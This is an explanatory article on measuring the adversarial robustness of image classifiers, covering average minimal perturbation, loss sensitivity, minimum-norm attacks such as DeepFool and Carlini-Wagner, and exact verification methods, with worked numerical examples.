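# Average minimal adversarial perturbation and loss sensitivity as measures of classifier robustness

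## The two measures and the ideas behind them

A classifier is a function that assigns an input to one of several classes, such as a photograph to "cat" or "dog", or an email to "spam" or "not spam". Its robustness is its ability to keep giving the right answer when the input changes slightly. Two numbers are often used to summarise robustness. The average minimal perturbation is the mean size, over a set of test inputs, of the smallest change that makes the classifier err. Loss sensitivity is the mean steepness of the classifier's loss as the input changes, where the loss is a number that is large when the classifier does badly on an input. A high average minimal perturbation or a low loss sensitivity is a good score.

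*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018), which documents an open-source software library from IBM, lists both measures among the possible metrics for assessing a classifier's robustness against adversarial attacks. In these attacks, someone deliberately alters an input to fool the classifier. The paper offers such metrics for measuring how vulnerable a classifier is to particular attacks and for judging whether a defence has helped. This purpose is narrower than establishing that a system in use is reliable, because such a system must also handle bad lighting, unfamiliar inputs and attackers who follow no limit on the size of a change.

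### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, with one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour image. The images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, are grey and have 28 by 28 pixels, so each is a list of 784 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each list is a point in a space with 784 dimensions, and changing the image means moving from that point to another.

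A neural network classifier takes an input and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which yields probabilities that sum to one. The network predicts the class with the highest probability. The decision boundary consists of the inputs where two classes tie for the highest probability.

The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Training lowers the average loss by adjusting the network's internal weights. Programmers use calculus to find the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and they can find the rate for each input value the same way. The input gradient is the list of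 these input rates, one per input value.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) showed that a change barely visible to a person can make an accurate network misclassify an image, and introduced the term "adversarial examples" for such altered inputs.

A classifier can have perfect test accuracy and almost no robustness, so robustness needs its own measure. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) illustrates this with tiny striped images. Images in one class contain a vertical line and images in the other a horizontal line, but every pixel also carries a faint offset, slightly positive in the first class and slightly negative in the second. A classifier that only adds up the pixels labels every image correctly, because the offset makes the sums differ between the classes. Shifting each pixel by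 perhaps a hundredth of the line's brightness cancels the offset and puts the image on the decision boundary.

### Distance to the decision boundary

Defining the "smallest" change requires a measure of size, called a norm. Suppose a change raises one input value by 0.3 and lowers another by 0.4. Its L0 size is the number of values changed, 2. Its L1 size is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.7. Its L2 size is its ordinary length, 0.5, and its L-infinity size is the largest absolute change, 0.4.

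For an input $x$ with correct class $y$, the minimal perturbation is the smallest step $r$ after which the classifier $C$ is wrong. Its size is the input's distance to the decision boundary:

$$\Delta(x) = \min_r \|r\| \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x+r) \neq y$$

The average minimal perturbation is the mean of these distances over $n$ test inputs:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta(x_i)$$

Published averages can differ in both the norm they use and how they scale it, which can easily make comparisons misleading. Fawzi and colleagues use the plain L2 length of the perturbation, the toolbox divides each perturbation's norm by the norm of the input, and Szegedy and colleagues divide the L2 length by the square root of the number of pixels. One of Szegedy and colleagues' MNIST networks has an average of 0.058 on their scale, which is about 1.6 in plain L2 because MNIST images have 784 pixels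 and the square root of 784 is 28.

Papers also differ on what counts as a successful attack. Szegedy and colleagues look for an error against the true label, while Fawzi and colleagues look for any change of prediction, whatever the true label is, and note that their figure is never the smaller of the two. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) also uses the change of prediction and points out a practical advantage: it can be estimated on unlabelled data, which is most of what a deployed system receives.

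The two definitions differ on inputs that the classifier already gets wrong. The distance is zero if the perturbation only has to produce an error, since no change is needed, but positive if it has to change the prediction. Some evaluators leave these inputs out. For example, if eight of ten test inputs are classified correctly at distance 1 from the boundary and two are misclassified at distance 0.5, the average is 0.8 with the misclassified inputs counted as zero, 0.9 with distance measured to a change of prediction, and 1.0 with the misclassified inputs left out. Leaving them out gives the highest average in this example, and a classifier can even raise its average under this convention by misclassifying its hardest inputs.

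A smaller difference is that Szegedy and colleagues require the altered input to remain a valid image, with every pixel between 0 and 1, while Fawzi and colleagues do not. This requirement can increase the distance but not reduce it.

Under any of these conventions, the figure is a mean. Fawzi and colleagues contrast it with the margin of a support vector machine, which is traditionally the distance from the boundary to the *closest* training point. A classifier can have a large mean even if a few inputs lie almost on the boundary or its accuracy is poor. In the MNIST experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, the model with the largest average distortion on the training images, 0.14, was a linear classifier deliberately held to very small weights, and it misclassified 20% of test digits. The network with an average distortion of 0.058 misclassified 1.64%.

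### Steepness of the loss

Loss sensitivity needs no search for a harmful change. One computes the input gradient at each test input, takes its length, and averages:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x_i, y_i)\|_2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$ the input gradient.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) explains why loss sensitivity is related to adversarial attacks. For a very small step, each input value contributes its change times the loss gradient for that value, and the change in loss is the sum of these contributions. Under random noise, some contributions are positive and others negative, so they largely cancel, but an attacker can choose the step so that they all raise the loss. If the step's L2 size is limited to ε, the best choice is along the gradient,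 which raises the loss by ε times the gradient's L2 norm. If the limit is in L-infinity, the best choice moves every input value by ε in the direction that raises the loss, and the rise is ε times the gradient's L1 norm. The usual L2 version of loss sensitivity therefore corresponds to an attacker with an L2 limit, and a study of L-infinity attacks should strictly use the gradient's L1 norm.

The argument is exact only for vanishingly small steps, because the gradient changes over longer ones. Still, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a close, one-to-one relation between average gradient norm and measured vulnerability in the networks they trained, which is good evidence that the straight-line approximation often holds well enough. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), however, computes the same average for defended networks, where a large gradient may mean that the loss surface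 is jagged and its gradients are of little use to an attacker, rather than that harmful changes are easy to find.

### One example in full

A simple example is a classifier with two inputs and two classes, positive and negative. It computes a score $s = 3x_1 + 4x_2$ and gives the positive class the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The decision boundary is the line where the score is zero. The test input is the point (2, 1), which belongs to the positive class. Its score is 6 + 4 = 10, the probability of the correct class is 0.99995, and the loss is about 0.000045.

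For a linear classifier, the distance is exactly the size of the score divided by the size of the weights, with the weights measured in a matching norm. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) gives this formula for three norms.

| Norm of the change | Divisor | Distance | A smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | largest weight, 4 | 2.5 | lower the second input by 2.5 |
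| L2 | length of (3, 4), which is 5 | 2 | lower the inputs by 1.2 and 1.6 |
| L-infinity | sum of the weights, 7 | 1.43 | lower both inputs by 1.43 |

The L2 step ends at (0.8, −0.6), where the score is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. This point is on the boundary, and reaching the boundary counts here as crossing it. Dividing the distance of 2 by the length of the input, √5 ≈ 2.24, gives a relative distance of 0.89.

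The loss falls as the score rises, at a rate equal to the probability of the wrong class, 0.0000454. The score rises by 3 for each unit of the first input and by 4 for each unit of the second, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is (−0.000136, −0.000182). Its length is 5 × 0.0000454, or about 0.00023.

Both numbers look good at this point, but they measure different things. Linear extrapolation from the gradient gives a rise in loss of 0.00045 for a step of length 2. The actual loss at the boundary is 0.69, about 1,500 times the predicted rise, because the loss is nearly flat where the classifier is confident and steepens only on the way to the boundary.

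Dividing both weights by ten, to (0.3, 0.4), changes neither the predictions nor the boundary, so the distance is still 2. But the score at (2, 1) drops from 10 to 1, the classifier gives its prediction a probability of only 73%, and the length of the gradient rises to 0.13, nearly 600 times its previous value. Loss sensitivity therefore depends on the classifier's confidence as well as on where its boundary lies.

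Within a single classifier, the two measures can agree on which input is less robust. In the earlier example with weights (3, 4), a second positive input at (0.2, 0.1) is 0.2 from the boundary and has a loss gradient of length 1.34, so the input nearer the boundary also has the steeper loss. Over the two inputs, the average minimal perturbation is 1.1 and the loss sensitivity is 0.67. The farther input accounts for ten elevenths of the average minimal perturbation, while the nearer one accounts for almost all of the loss sensitivity.

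### Robust accuracy and the area under its curve

Evaluators more often report robust accuracy: the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right under every change up to a fixed size ε. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, set it beside the average distance and explain what separates them. Robust accuracy answers a security question about an attacker of a given strength, whereas the average distance needs no assumption about strength. (It does still depend on the norm and on the test data.)

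The robustness curve plots robust accuracy against ε. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) define its height at ε as the share of inputs whose minimal distance exceeds ε. At ε = 0, this is ordinary accuracy. In practice, one sorts the distances and sweeps a threshold across them, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes. Göpfert and colleagues plot the share of errors instead, so their curves rise with ε.

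The average minimal perturbation is exactly the area under this curve. Consider one input at distance Δ, and draw a line at height 1 for every size of change that the classifier withstands there and at height 0 for every larger size. The line runs at height 1 from 0 to Δ and then drops, so the area beneath it is Δ. The robustness curve, written $\rho(\varepsilon)$ below, is the average of these lines over all inputs, and its area is the average of their areas:

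$$\int_0^\infty \rho(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\int_0^\infty \mathbb{1}[\Delta(x_i) > \varepsilon]\,d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta(x_i)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The identity requires that a perturbation count as adversarial when it makes the prediction differ from the true label, and that inputs already misclassified have a minimal perturbation of size zero.

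For example, four inputs at distances 0, 1, 2 and 5 have a mean distance of 2. The curve is at 75% up to size 1, 50% from 1 to 2 and 25% from 2 to 5, so the area under it is also 2 (0.75 + 0.5 + 0.75).

A second classifier on which all four inputs lie at distance 2 has the same average. It withstands changes of size 1.5 on 100% of the inputs, while the first classifier withstands them on 50%. At size 3, the second withstands the changes on none of the inputs and the first on 25%. Which classifier is more robust depends on the size of the changes an attacker can make, so no single number can rank the two for every size. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) shows more generally that for any two separate sets of perturbation sizes, one can construct data and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier is more robust throughout the first set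 and the other throughout the second.

One compromise, used in *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), is to measure the area only up to a chosen maximum perturbation size and divide by that size, which gives a score between 0 and 1. With a maximum of 2, the second classifier scores 1 and the first 0.625, because the input at distance 5 now counts as 2. But choosing a maximum reintroduces an assumption about the attacker's strength.

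### Bounds from above and from below

The formula gives the minimal distances for a linear classifier, but for a neural network they have to be estimated with a minimum-norm attack, an algorithm that searches for the smallest harmful change. Any harmful change the attack finds is at least as large as the true minimum and may be much larger, so an average computed from attacks is an upper bound on the true average. As Scionis and colleagues note, a high score may reflect a strong defence or merely a weak attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* includes a sanity check that lets the attack make changes of any size. The attack should then always succeed, because it can turn the input into a picture of something else, so an attack that still fails is faulty.

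A proof instead gives a lower bound on the distance, called the certified radius, by showing that no smaller change alters the prediction. Finding the exact minimum is very hard. For ReLU networks, whose units pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero, the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method has a running time that stays manageable as networks grow. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) therefore presents algorithms that compute a certified radius quickly. On small networks, the exact minimum was two to three times this radius, and the algorithms ran more than 10,000 times faster than the exact search.

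Robust accuracy has the same pair of bounds. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses the share of inputs proven robust as the lower bound and the share that survives strong attacks as the upper bound. The gap between them depends on the network and the size of the perturbation. *FocusBranch* (2026), a tool for proving robustness in the L0 norm, verified 2,799 of 3,189 test cases at limits of three to six changed pixels, and the verified share fell from 99.8% at three pixels to 86.6% at five.

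Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, brought the two bounds together on one very small network, which had fewer than 100 hidden units and classified MNIST digits with 97% accuracy. They took ten images and, for each of the nine wrong digits, ran a strong attack that tried to make the network classify the image as that digit. The size of the change it found was the initial upper bound, and the initial lower bound was zero. A program named Reluplex then tested a size in between. It either proved that no adversarial change that small existed, which raised the lower bound, or found one, which lowered the upper bound. They repeated this until the gap was below 0.001.

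Of the 90 searches, 38 finished. In those, the attack's average L-infinity distance was 0.042 and the average proven minimum was 0.038. In many individual cases, the true minimum was 30% or 40% below what the attack had found. The attack follows the gradient downhill, so it can settle in a local minimum that is not the global one. The finished searches were the easier ones, since the attack's average over all 90 was 0.063.

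The attack's average still worked well for comparing two networks. Carlini and colleagues repeated the exercise on a copy of the network after adversarial training, which is training on inputs perturbed to fool it. On the 35 searches that finished for both networks, the attack's average rose from 0.042 to 0.18 and the proven minimum rose from 0.039 to 0.165, so both increased a little more than fourfold.

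## DeepFool and the measurement of distance to the decision boundary

The average distance that Fawzi and colleagues defined in 2015 is a mean, while the margin of a support vector machine is a minimum. The two can also be measured in different spaces, because some support vector machines transform the input before drawing a straight boundary, and their margin is a distance in the transformed space. The average distance is measured in the original input space, where an attacker makes changes, so it better reflects what an attacker has to do.

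On the striped images of Fawzi and colleagues, the classifier that adds up the pixels puts every image at the same distance from the boundary, so the minimum and the average are equal. That distance is $\sqrt{d}\,a$, where $d$ is the number of pixels in each image and $a$ is the faint offset. For an image of two by two pixels with an offset of 0.05, it is 0.1, while the line is a full unit brighter than the background. Fawzi and colleagues also prove that no other linear classifier with perfect accuracy has a larger average on these images. A poor average can therefore reflect a limit of a whole family of classifiers, which better training within the family would not overcome. A quadratic classifier, which can detect the direction of the line, is much more robust on the same images, and fooling it takes a change that visibly alters the line.

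They also show that random noise is a bad way to find the distance. To change a linear classifier's label, the noise has to be longer than the worst-case change by a factor proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, because a random step in many dimensions is almost parallel to the boundary. For an MNIST digit, $\sqrt{d}$ is 28. A classifier can tolerate a lot of random noise even when a very small change in another direction would cause an error, so measuring the distance requires searching for the direction in which the boundary is closest.

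### DeepFool step by step

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) provided a search fast enough for large networks. The distance formula is exact for a linear classifier, and a network is roughly linear over a short distance. DeepFool therefore applies the formula to a linear approximation of the network, moves to the approximation's boundary, and then approximates the network again from there.

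Here $f_k(x)$ is the logit of class $k$, and $\hat{y}$ is the class that the network predicts for the original input. At the current point $x_i$, DeepFool computes the difference $f_{\hat{y}}(x_i) - f_k(x_i)$ for every other class $k$, and the gradient of that difference with respect to the input.

$$f'_k = f_k(x_i) - f_{\hat{y}}(x_i), \qquad w'_k = \nabla f_k(x_i) - \nabla f_{\hat{y}}(x_i)$$

The ratio $|f'_k| / \|w'_k\|_2$ is the distance to the boundary with class $k$, if the network really were linear. The algorithm picks the class $l$ with the smallest ratio and steps straight to its approximate boundary:

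$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \frac{|f'_l|}{\|w'_l\|_2^2}\, w'_l$$

DeepFool repeats this step until the prediction changes, and the perturbation is the sum of all the steps. Because the search tends to end exactly on the boundary, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the perturbation by 1.02 to push the input across. They found that fewer than three steps were usually enough.

In the earlier linear example, with score $3x_1 + 4x_2$ and input (2, 1), one can set the positive class's logit to the score and the negative class's to zero. Then $f' = -10$ and $w' = (-3, -4)$, which has length 5, so the ratio $|f'|/\|w'\|$ is 2. The step is 10/25 of (−3, −4), or (−1.2, −1.6), and it reaches the exact nearest boundary point, (0.8, −0.6), in one round. Dividing the weights by ten divides both the score and the gradient by ten, so the ratio is still 2.

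When the boundary is curved, DeepFool may not find the closest point on it. Suppose a classifier gives the positive class whenever $x_1 x_2$ exceeds 1, with score $x_1 x_2 - 1$, and the input is (3, 1). The score is 2 and its gradient is (1, 3), so the first step is (−0.2, −0.6), to (2.8, 0.4), where the score is 0.12. A second step of (−0.006, −0.042) brings the point almost exactly onto the boundary, at a distance of 0.674 from the start. The closest boundary point is near (2.923, 0.342), at a distance of 0.662. DeepFool misses it because each step moves towards the nearest boundary from the current point, with no correction for distance from the original input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that the method is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

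### The first averages for large networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran DeepFool on six networks and three image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). They divided the L2 length of each perturbation by the L2 length of the image and averaged the results. For comparison, they computed the same average for the penalised search of Szegedy and colleagues and for the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the same amount in a single step, in whichever direction raises the loss.

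| Network and images | Test error | DeepFool | Szegedy and colleagues | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.12 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.13 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 42.6% | 0.0027 | not run | 0.035 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 31.3% | 0.0019 | not run | 0.047 |

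GoogLeNet's 0.0019 means that, on average, a perturbation with about one five-hundredth of the image's norm was enough to change the classification. DeepFool's averages are also a little below those of the older penalised search, and it is much faster. On the Network in Network model, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image, while the older search took more than 50.

Part of the large gap between DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method comes from how the comparison was set up. "DeepFool: a simple and accurate method to fool deep neural networks" used one step size per network for the fast gradient sign method, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of the images, so images near the boundary received far larger changes than they needed. The fast gradient sign method is also better suited to L-infinity, since changing every pixel produces a large L2 norm. On the four smaller networks, DeepFool's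 average perturbations were two to three times smaller in L-infinity, compared with between 3.5 and a little over 5 times smaller in L2.

More troubling, the order of the last two rows in the table depends on the attack. Of these two ImageNet networks, CaffeNet appears more robust than GoogLeNet under DeepFool but less robust under the fast gradient sign method. A weak attack can inflate the scores of different networks by different factors, and so rank the wrong network first.

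Measuring robustness with the fast gradient sign method can also hide the effects of a defence. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues further trained the Network in Network model on fast gradient sign examples and tracked its robustness with both that method and DeepFool. The fast gradient sign measurements showed a larger benefit than DeepFool's and did not reveal an initial loss of robustness after the first pass through the data. In other runs, further training on DeepFool's smaller perturbations raised the average minimal perturbation by about 50% on the MNIST networks and about 40% on Network in Network. Because DeepFool both generated the training examples and measured the results in those runs, the gains could partly be specific to DeepFool.

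### The Carlini-Wagner attack

A year later, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) returned to the penalised search and improved almost every part of it. Their work made it clearer how much DeepFool had overstated the distance to the decision boundary.

The difficulty with the original problem is its constraint. "The prediction must change" is either true or false, so it offers no slope for a gradient method to follow. A penalised search replaces the constraint with a second term in the quantity to minimise. For an attack that aims at a target class $t$, Carlini and Wagner minimise

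$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} f_i(x+\delta) - f_t(x+\delta),\; 0\Big)$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation. The second term measures by how much the target class trails the leading class, and it is zero once the target has caught up. The constant $c$ sets how much the attack cares about success relative to size.

In the linear example, the second term is $c$ times the score, as long as the score is positive. With $c = 0.4$, the best compromise is the perturbation (−0.6, −0.8), which leaves a score of 5, so the attack fails. With $c = 0.8$, it is (−1.2, −1.6), exactly the minimal perturbation, and every larger $c$ gives the same result. For a network, however, if $c$ is too large, the first few steps of gradient descent reduce the score as fast as possible with little regard for the perturbation's size, and the final perturbation is larger than necessary. Carlini and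 Wagner therefore search for the smallest $c$ that succeeds. In their comparison of designs, they try 20 values per image and run 10,000 steps of gradient descent for each.

They compared seven penalty formulas, and the average distance found with the worst was three times that found with the best. Cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, did badly because it is almost flat where the network is confident. Its average gradient was about $2^{-20}$ at the original images and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial ones, a ratio of roughly 500,000, so no single $c$ can suit both the start and the end of the search. Differences between logits change much more evenly during the search.

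To keep every pixel between 0 and 1, they also write the altered image as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1)$ and search over $w$, which can take any value. They start the search from several random points near the image to avoid getting stuck in a poor local minimum.

With the easiest wrong class as the target, Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced the average L2 distance from DeepFool's 2.11 to 1.36 on MNIST, from 0.85 to 0.17 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.91 to 0.32 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 network was only 80% accurate, and Carlini and Wagner count a misclassified image as needing no change, but zero distances for a fifth of the images could explain only a small part of the fivefold gap. This does not affect the ImageNet result, because the network had classified all of those images correctly. In L-infinity the gains were smaller, and on CIFAR-10 the attack's average of 0.0092 was slightly worse than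 the 0.0078 of an older attack that repeats the fast gradient sign step.

The network was the same in each comparison, so a reader who saw 0.85 in one paper and 0.17 in another could easily have credited a defence with a fivefold improvement that came entirely from the choice of attack. Carlini and Wagner used their attack to break defensive distillation, a defence that had stopped earlier attacks. Their L2 attack typically ran 10 to 100 times slower than previous attacks.

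### Three later attacks

Most of that time goes into finding $c$. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found that the best value on MNIST varied between $2^{-11}$ and $2^{5}$ from image to image. Their attack, DDN, does not need $c$ because it handles the perturbation's size separately from its direction. The gradient sets the direction, and the size is a radius around the original image. The radius grows by a small percentage whenever the current point is still classified correctly and shrinks by the same percentage whenever it is not. In the linear example, the radius starts at 1, where the point (1.4, 0.2) still has a score of 5, so it grows until it passes 2 and then oscillates around that value.

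DDN took less than ten minutes to attack 1,000 ImageNet images, while the Carlini-Wagner attack took more than 35 hours and found larger perturbations on average. DDN's speed made it practical to train on near-minimal perturbations. Rony and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 67.6% accuracy against perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 0.5, compared with 56.1% for a network trained with the best-known adversarial training method of the time.

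The FAB attack, introduced by Croce and Hein (2019) in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, corrects the weakness in DeepFool shown by the curved example. It keeps DeepFool's straight-line approximation of the boundary, but in each round it finds two points on that line, the one closest to the current point and the one closest to the original input. The next point is a weighted average of the two. In the curved example, the approximation at (2.8, 0.4) is the line $0.4x_1 + 2.8x_2 = 2.12$. The closest point on it to the original input (3, 1) is about (2.906, 0.342), at a distance of 0.665, compared with 0.674 for DeepFool's final point and a true minimum of 0.662. Whenever FAB finds a misclassified point, it moves a tenth of the way back towards the original before continuing, so it gradually moves along the boundary towards closer points.

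Croce and Hein prove that multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves FAB's result unchanged. Scaling up the logits can make a network so confident that the cross-entropy gradient shrinks almost to zero. An attack that follows this gradient then stalls, although the decision boundary has not moved. FAB's invariance to scaling makes it less susceptible to gradient masking, where a model's gradients are useless to an attacker although small adversarial perturbations still exist.

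Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, applied the idea of an adjustable size to the L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity norms in an attack called FMN. As *HO-FMN* (2024) describes it, each round shrinks the permitted size if the current point fools the network, and moves the perturbation towards misclassification within that size. The first rounds have no size limit, so the search can explore before it starts reducing the perturbation's size. Pintor and colleagues report that FMN finds smaller perturbations than earlier attacks in L0, L1 and L-infinity, and similar ones in L2.

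The measured distance also depends on the attack's settings. *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) treats FMN's loss, optimiser and step-size schedule as choices to tune. Croce and Hein argue that no attack is best on every network and dataset, so an evaluator can run several and keep the smallest change found for each input. Evaluations of these attacks report either the mean or the median, which is the size of change at which half of the attacks succeed (*AttackBench*, 2024). For the earlier four inputs at distances 0, 1, 2 and 5, the mean is 2 and the median is 1.5. Moving the last input from 5 to 50 would raise the mean to 13.25 and leave the median unchanged.

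### How far the estimates lie from the truth

Carlini and colleagues compared the Carlini-Wagner attack with Reluplex's proven minima and found an average gap of about 12% in L-infinity distance. They found the same gap on the adversarially trained copy of the network, where 81 of the 90 searches finished. The average distance there was 0.211 for the attack and 0.193 for the proven minima. This is reassuring because a defence that merely hindered the attack would have widened the gap.

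When the attack did badly for one target class, though, it often did badly for others on the same image. On the adversarially trained network, the true minima for a picture of a 9 were 21% to 47% better than those the attack had found. In the worst cases, gradient descent had started off in the wrong direction. Random starting points did not help much. A small initial step towards the true minimum did, but this requires already knowing where the minimum is. Rerunning the attack with new random starts therefore gives only weak evidence that it has found the minimum.

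Adversarial training raised the average minimal perturbation, but the proven minimum fell in 7 of the 35 searches that finished on both networks, by 12.8% on average. The training made those attacks easier, which the overall average does not show.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, made exact computation much faster. The ReLU units in their networks act like switches, on for positive inputs and off for negative ones. If one knew the position of every switch, the network would be linear and the minimal perturbation easy to compute. The hard part is the number of possible combinations. Tjeng and colleagues describe a unit with input $z$ and output $y$ by four inequalities and a switch variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1, where $l$ and $u$ are proven lower and upper limits on $z$:

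$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \le z - l(1-a)$$

With $a = 0$, the first and third constraints force $y$ to be 0. With $a = 1$, the second and fourth force $y$ to equal $z$. An off-the-shelf optimisation program can then search over the switches. This is feasible because small input changes cannot flip most of them. If $l$ is above zero or $u$ is below it, the unit stays in one state throughout the permitted region and needs no switch variable. In one MNIST network with 4,804 units, changes of up to 0.1 to a typical image could flip only about 121, and on more than 95% of the images the program did not have to try any switch positions.

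To compute exact minimal distances, they used small MNIST networks with two or three layers of 20 units and averaged over 100 digits. Their program was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. Like Weng and colleagues, they found that the true distance in L-infinity was more than twice the best certified radius. A good attack would have come much closer to the true distance, if the 12% gap on Carlini and colleagues' similarly small network is any guide.

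On larger networks, they computed exact robust accuracy at a fixed size of change and compared it with accuracy under projected gradient descent (PGD), a strong attack that searches for any harmful change within that size. Four networks with the same 4,804-unit design show how PGD's performance varies. All four were trained with a method that aims for provable robustness, but for different sizes of change. The last column, calculated from the other figures, gives the share of vulnerable images that PGD missed, excluding images the network misclassified even without a change.

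| Permitted change (L-infinity) | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Exact worst-case error | Vulnerable images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

An adversarially trained network with 400 units had results similar to those in the first row. Its error was 9.03% when estimated with PGD and 9.74% when computed exactly.

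Tjeng and colleagues traced the misses to images whose true minimal distance was just below the perturbation limit. For these images, the region containing adversarial examples is small, and the attack has to start in the right place to reach it. They point out that someone could exploit this by training a network so that many of its adversarial examples lie just inside the limit, where PGD rarely finds them. When many images are near the limit, a modest error in distance can also cause a large error in robust accuracy. If an attack overstates every distance by 12%, an image at a true distance of 0.095 appears to be at 0.106 and is counted as safe at a limit of 0.1.

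For the networks it could solve completely, the program took about ten hours on eight processors to process the full MNIST test set of 10,000 images, or roughly 3.5 seconds an image. The largest network had 107,496 units and classified CIFAR-10 images, and the program ran out of time on only 0.31% of them. But that network misclassified 73% of the unperturbed test images, which made it too inaccurate for practical use.

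Network size was a poor predictor of how hard a network was to verify. A network with 500 units took an average of 312 seconds per image, and the program could only narrow its worst-case error to between 14.4% and 30.8%. When Tjeng and colleagues set 80% of the weights in its first layer and 25% in its second to zero, the upper bound fell to 18.3%, while its error on unaltered images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. An adversarially trained network with the 4,804-unit design took 136 seconds per image, compared with 3.5 for one of the same design trained for provable robustness, because about 546 of its units could switch between active and inactive, compared with 121.

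These results are from the late 2010s. Exact methods had already passed 107,496 units by then, so that number is not their limit in 2026. Any such unit count should also be reported with the training method, the size of the permitted change and the accuracy. The exact results here cover handwritten digits and small photographs. For the ImageNet networks measured with DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, the published averages are upper bounds, and there are no exact figures to check them against.

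## Loss sensitivity, from a study of memorization to a robustness score

Computing exact distances took Tjeng and colleagues seconds or minutes per image, and even DeepFool needs several rounds of gradients. Loss sensitivity needs only one gradient per image, so it takes much less computation. It started as a way to find out whether a network memorizes its training examples or learns patterns that they share.

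### Memorizing and learning

Neural networks can fit training data made of pure noise. Noise has no pattern to learn, so a network that fits it must be memorizing each example. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, investigated whether networks treat real data the same way. They had no direct measure of how far a network had memorized an example, so they measured how strongly each example affected the loss later in training:

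$$g_x^t = \left\|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_t}{\partial x}\right\|_1$$

Here $x$ is an example the network has already trained on, and $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the average loss after $t$ training updates. The example's loss-sensitivity, as Arpit and colleagues define it, is the average of $g_x^t$ over the training steps.

In the 2017 study, the image changes during training, which alters the weight update made on that image, every later update, and so the later loss. Arpit and colleagues treated the whole sequence of updates as one calculation and differentiated back through it. The input gradient defined earlier differs because it describes a trained network whose weights stay fixed while the image changes.

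The two gradients can differ widely, even in a classifier with a single weight. Suppose its score is the weight times the input, and the weight starts at zero. One training step on a positive example at 4, with a learning rate of 1, moves the weight to 2. A second positive example at 1 then has a loss of 0.127, which falls at a rate of about 0.06 per unit increase in the first example. The ordinary input gradient at the first example has a size of only 0.0007, because the trained classifier gives that example a probability close to 1 of being positive. An example can therefore influence training even if the loss around it is nearly flat afterwards.

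For the main experiment, Arpit and colleagues trained a small network, with two layers of 16 units, on 1,000 MNIST digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. Loss-sensitivity was high for only some of the real digits but for virtually all of the examples in random data. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all values are equal and approaches 1 when a few examples account for nearly the whole total, was therefore higher for the real digits. Real and random data still gave different results when every example had its own class, which forced the network to tell all the examples apart. Using the L2 or L-infinity norm instead of L1 changed little.

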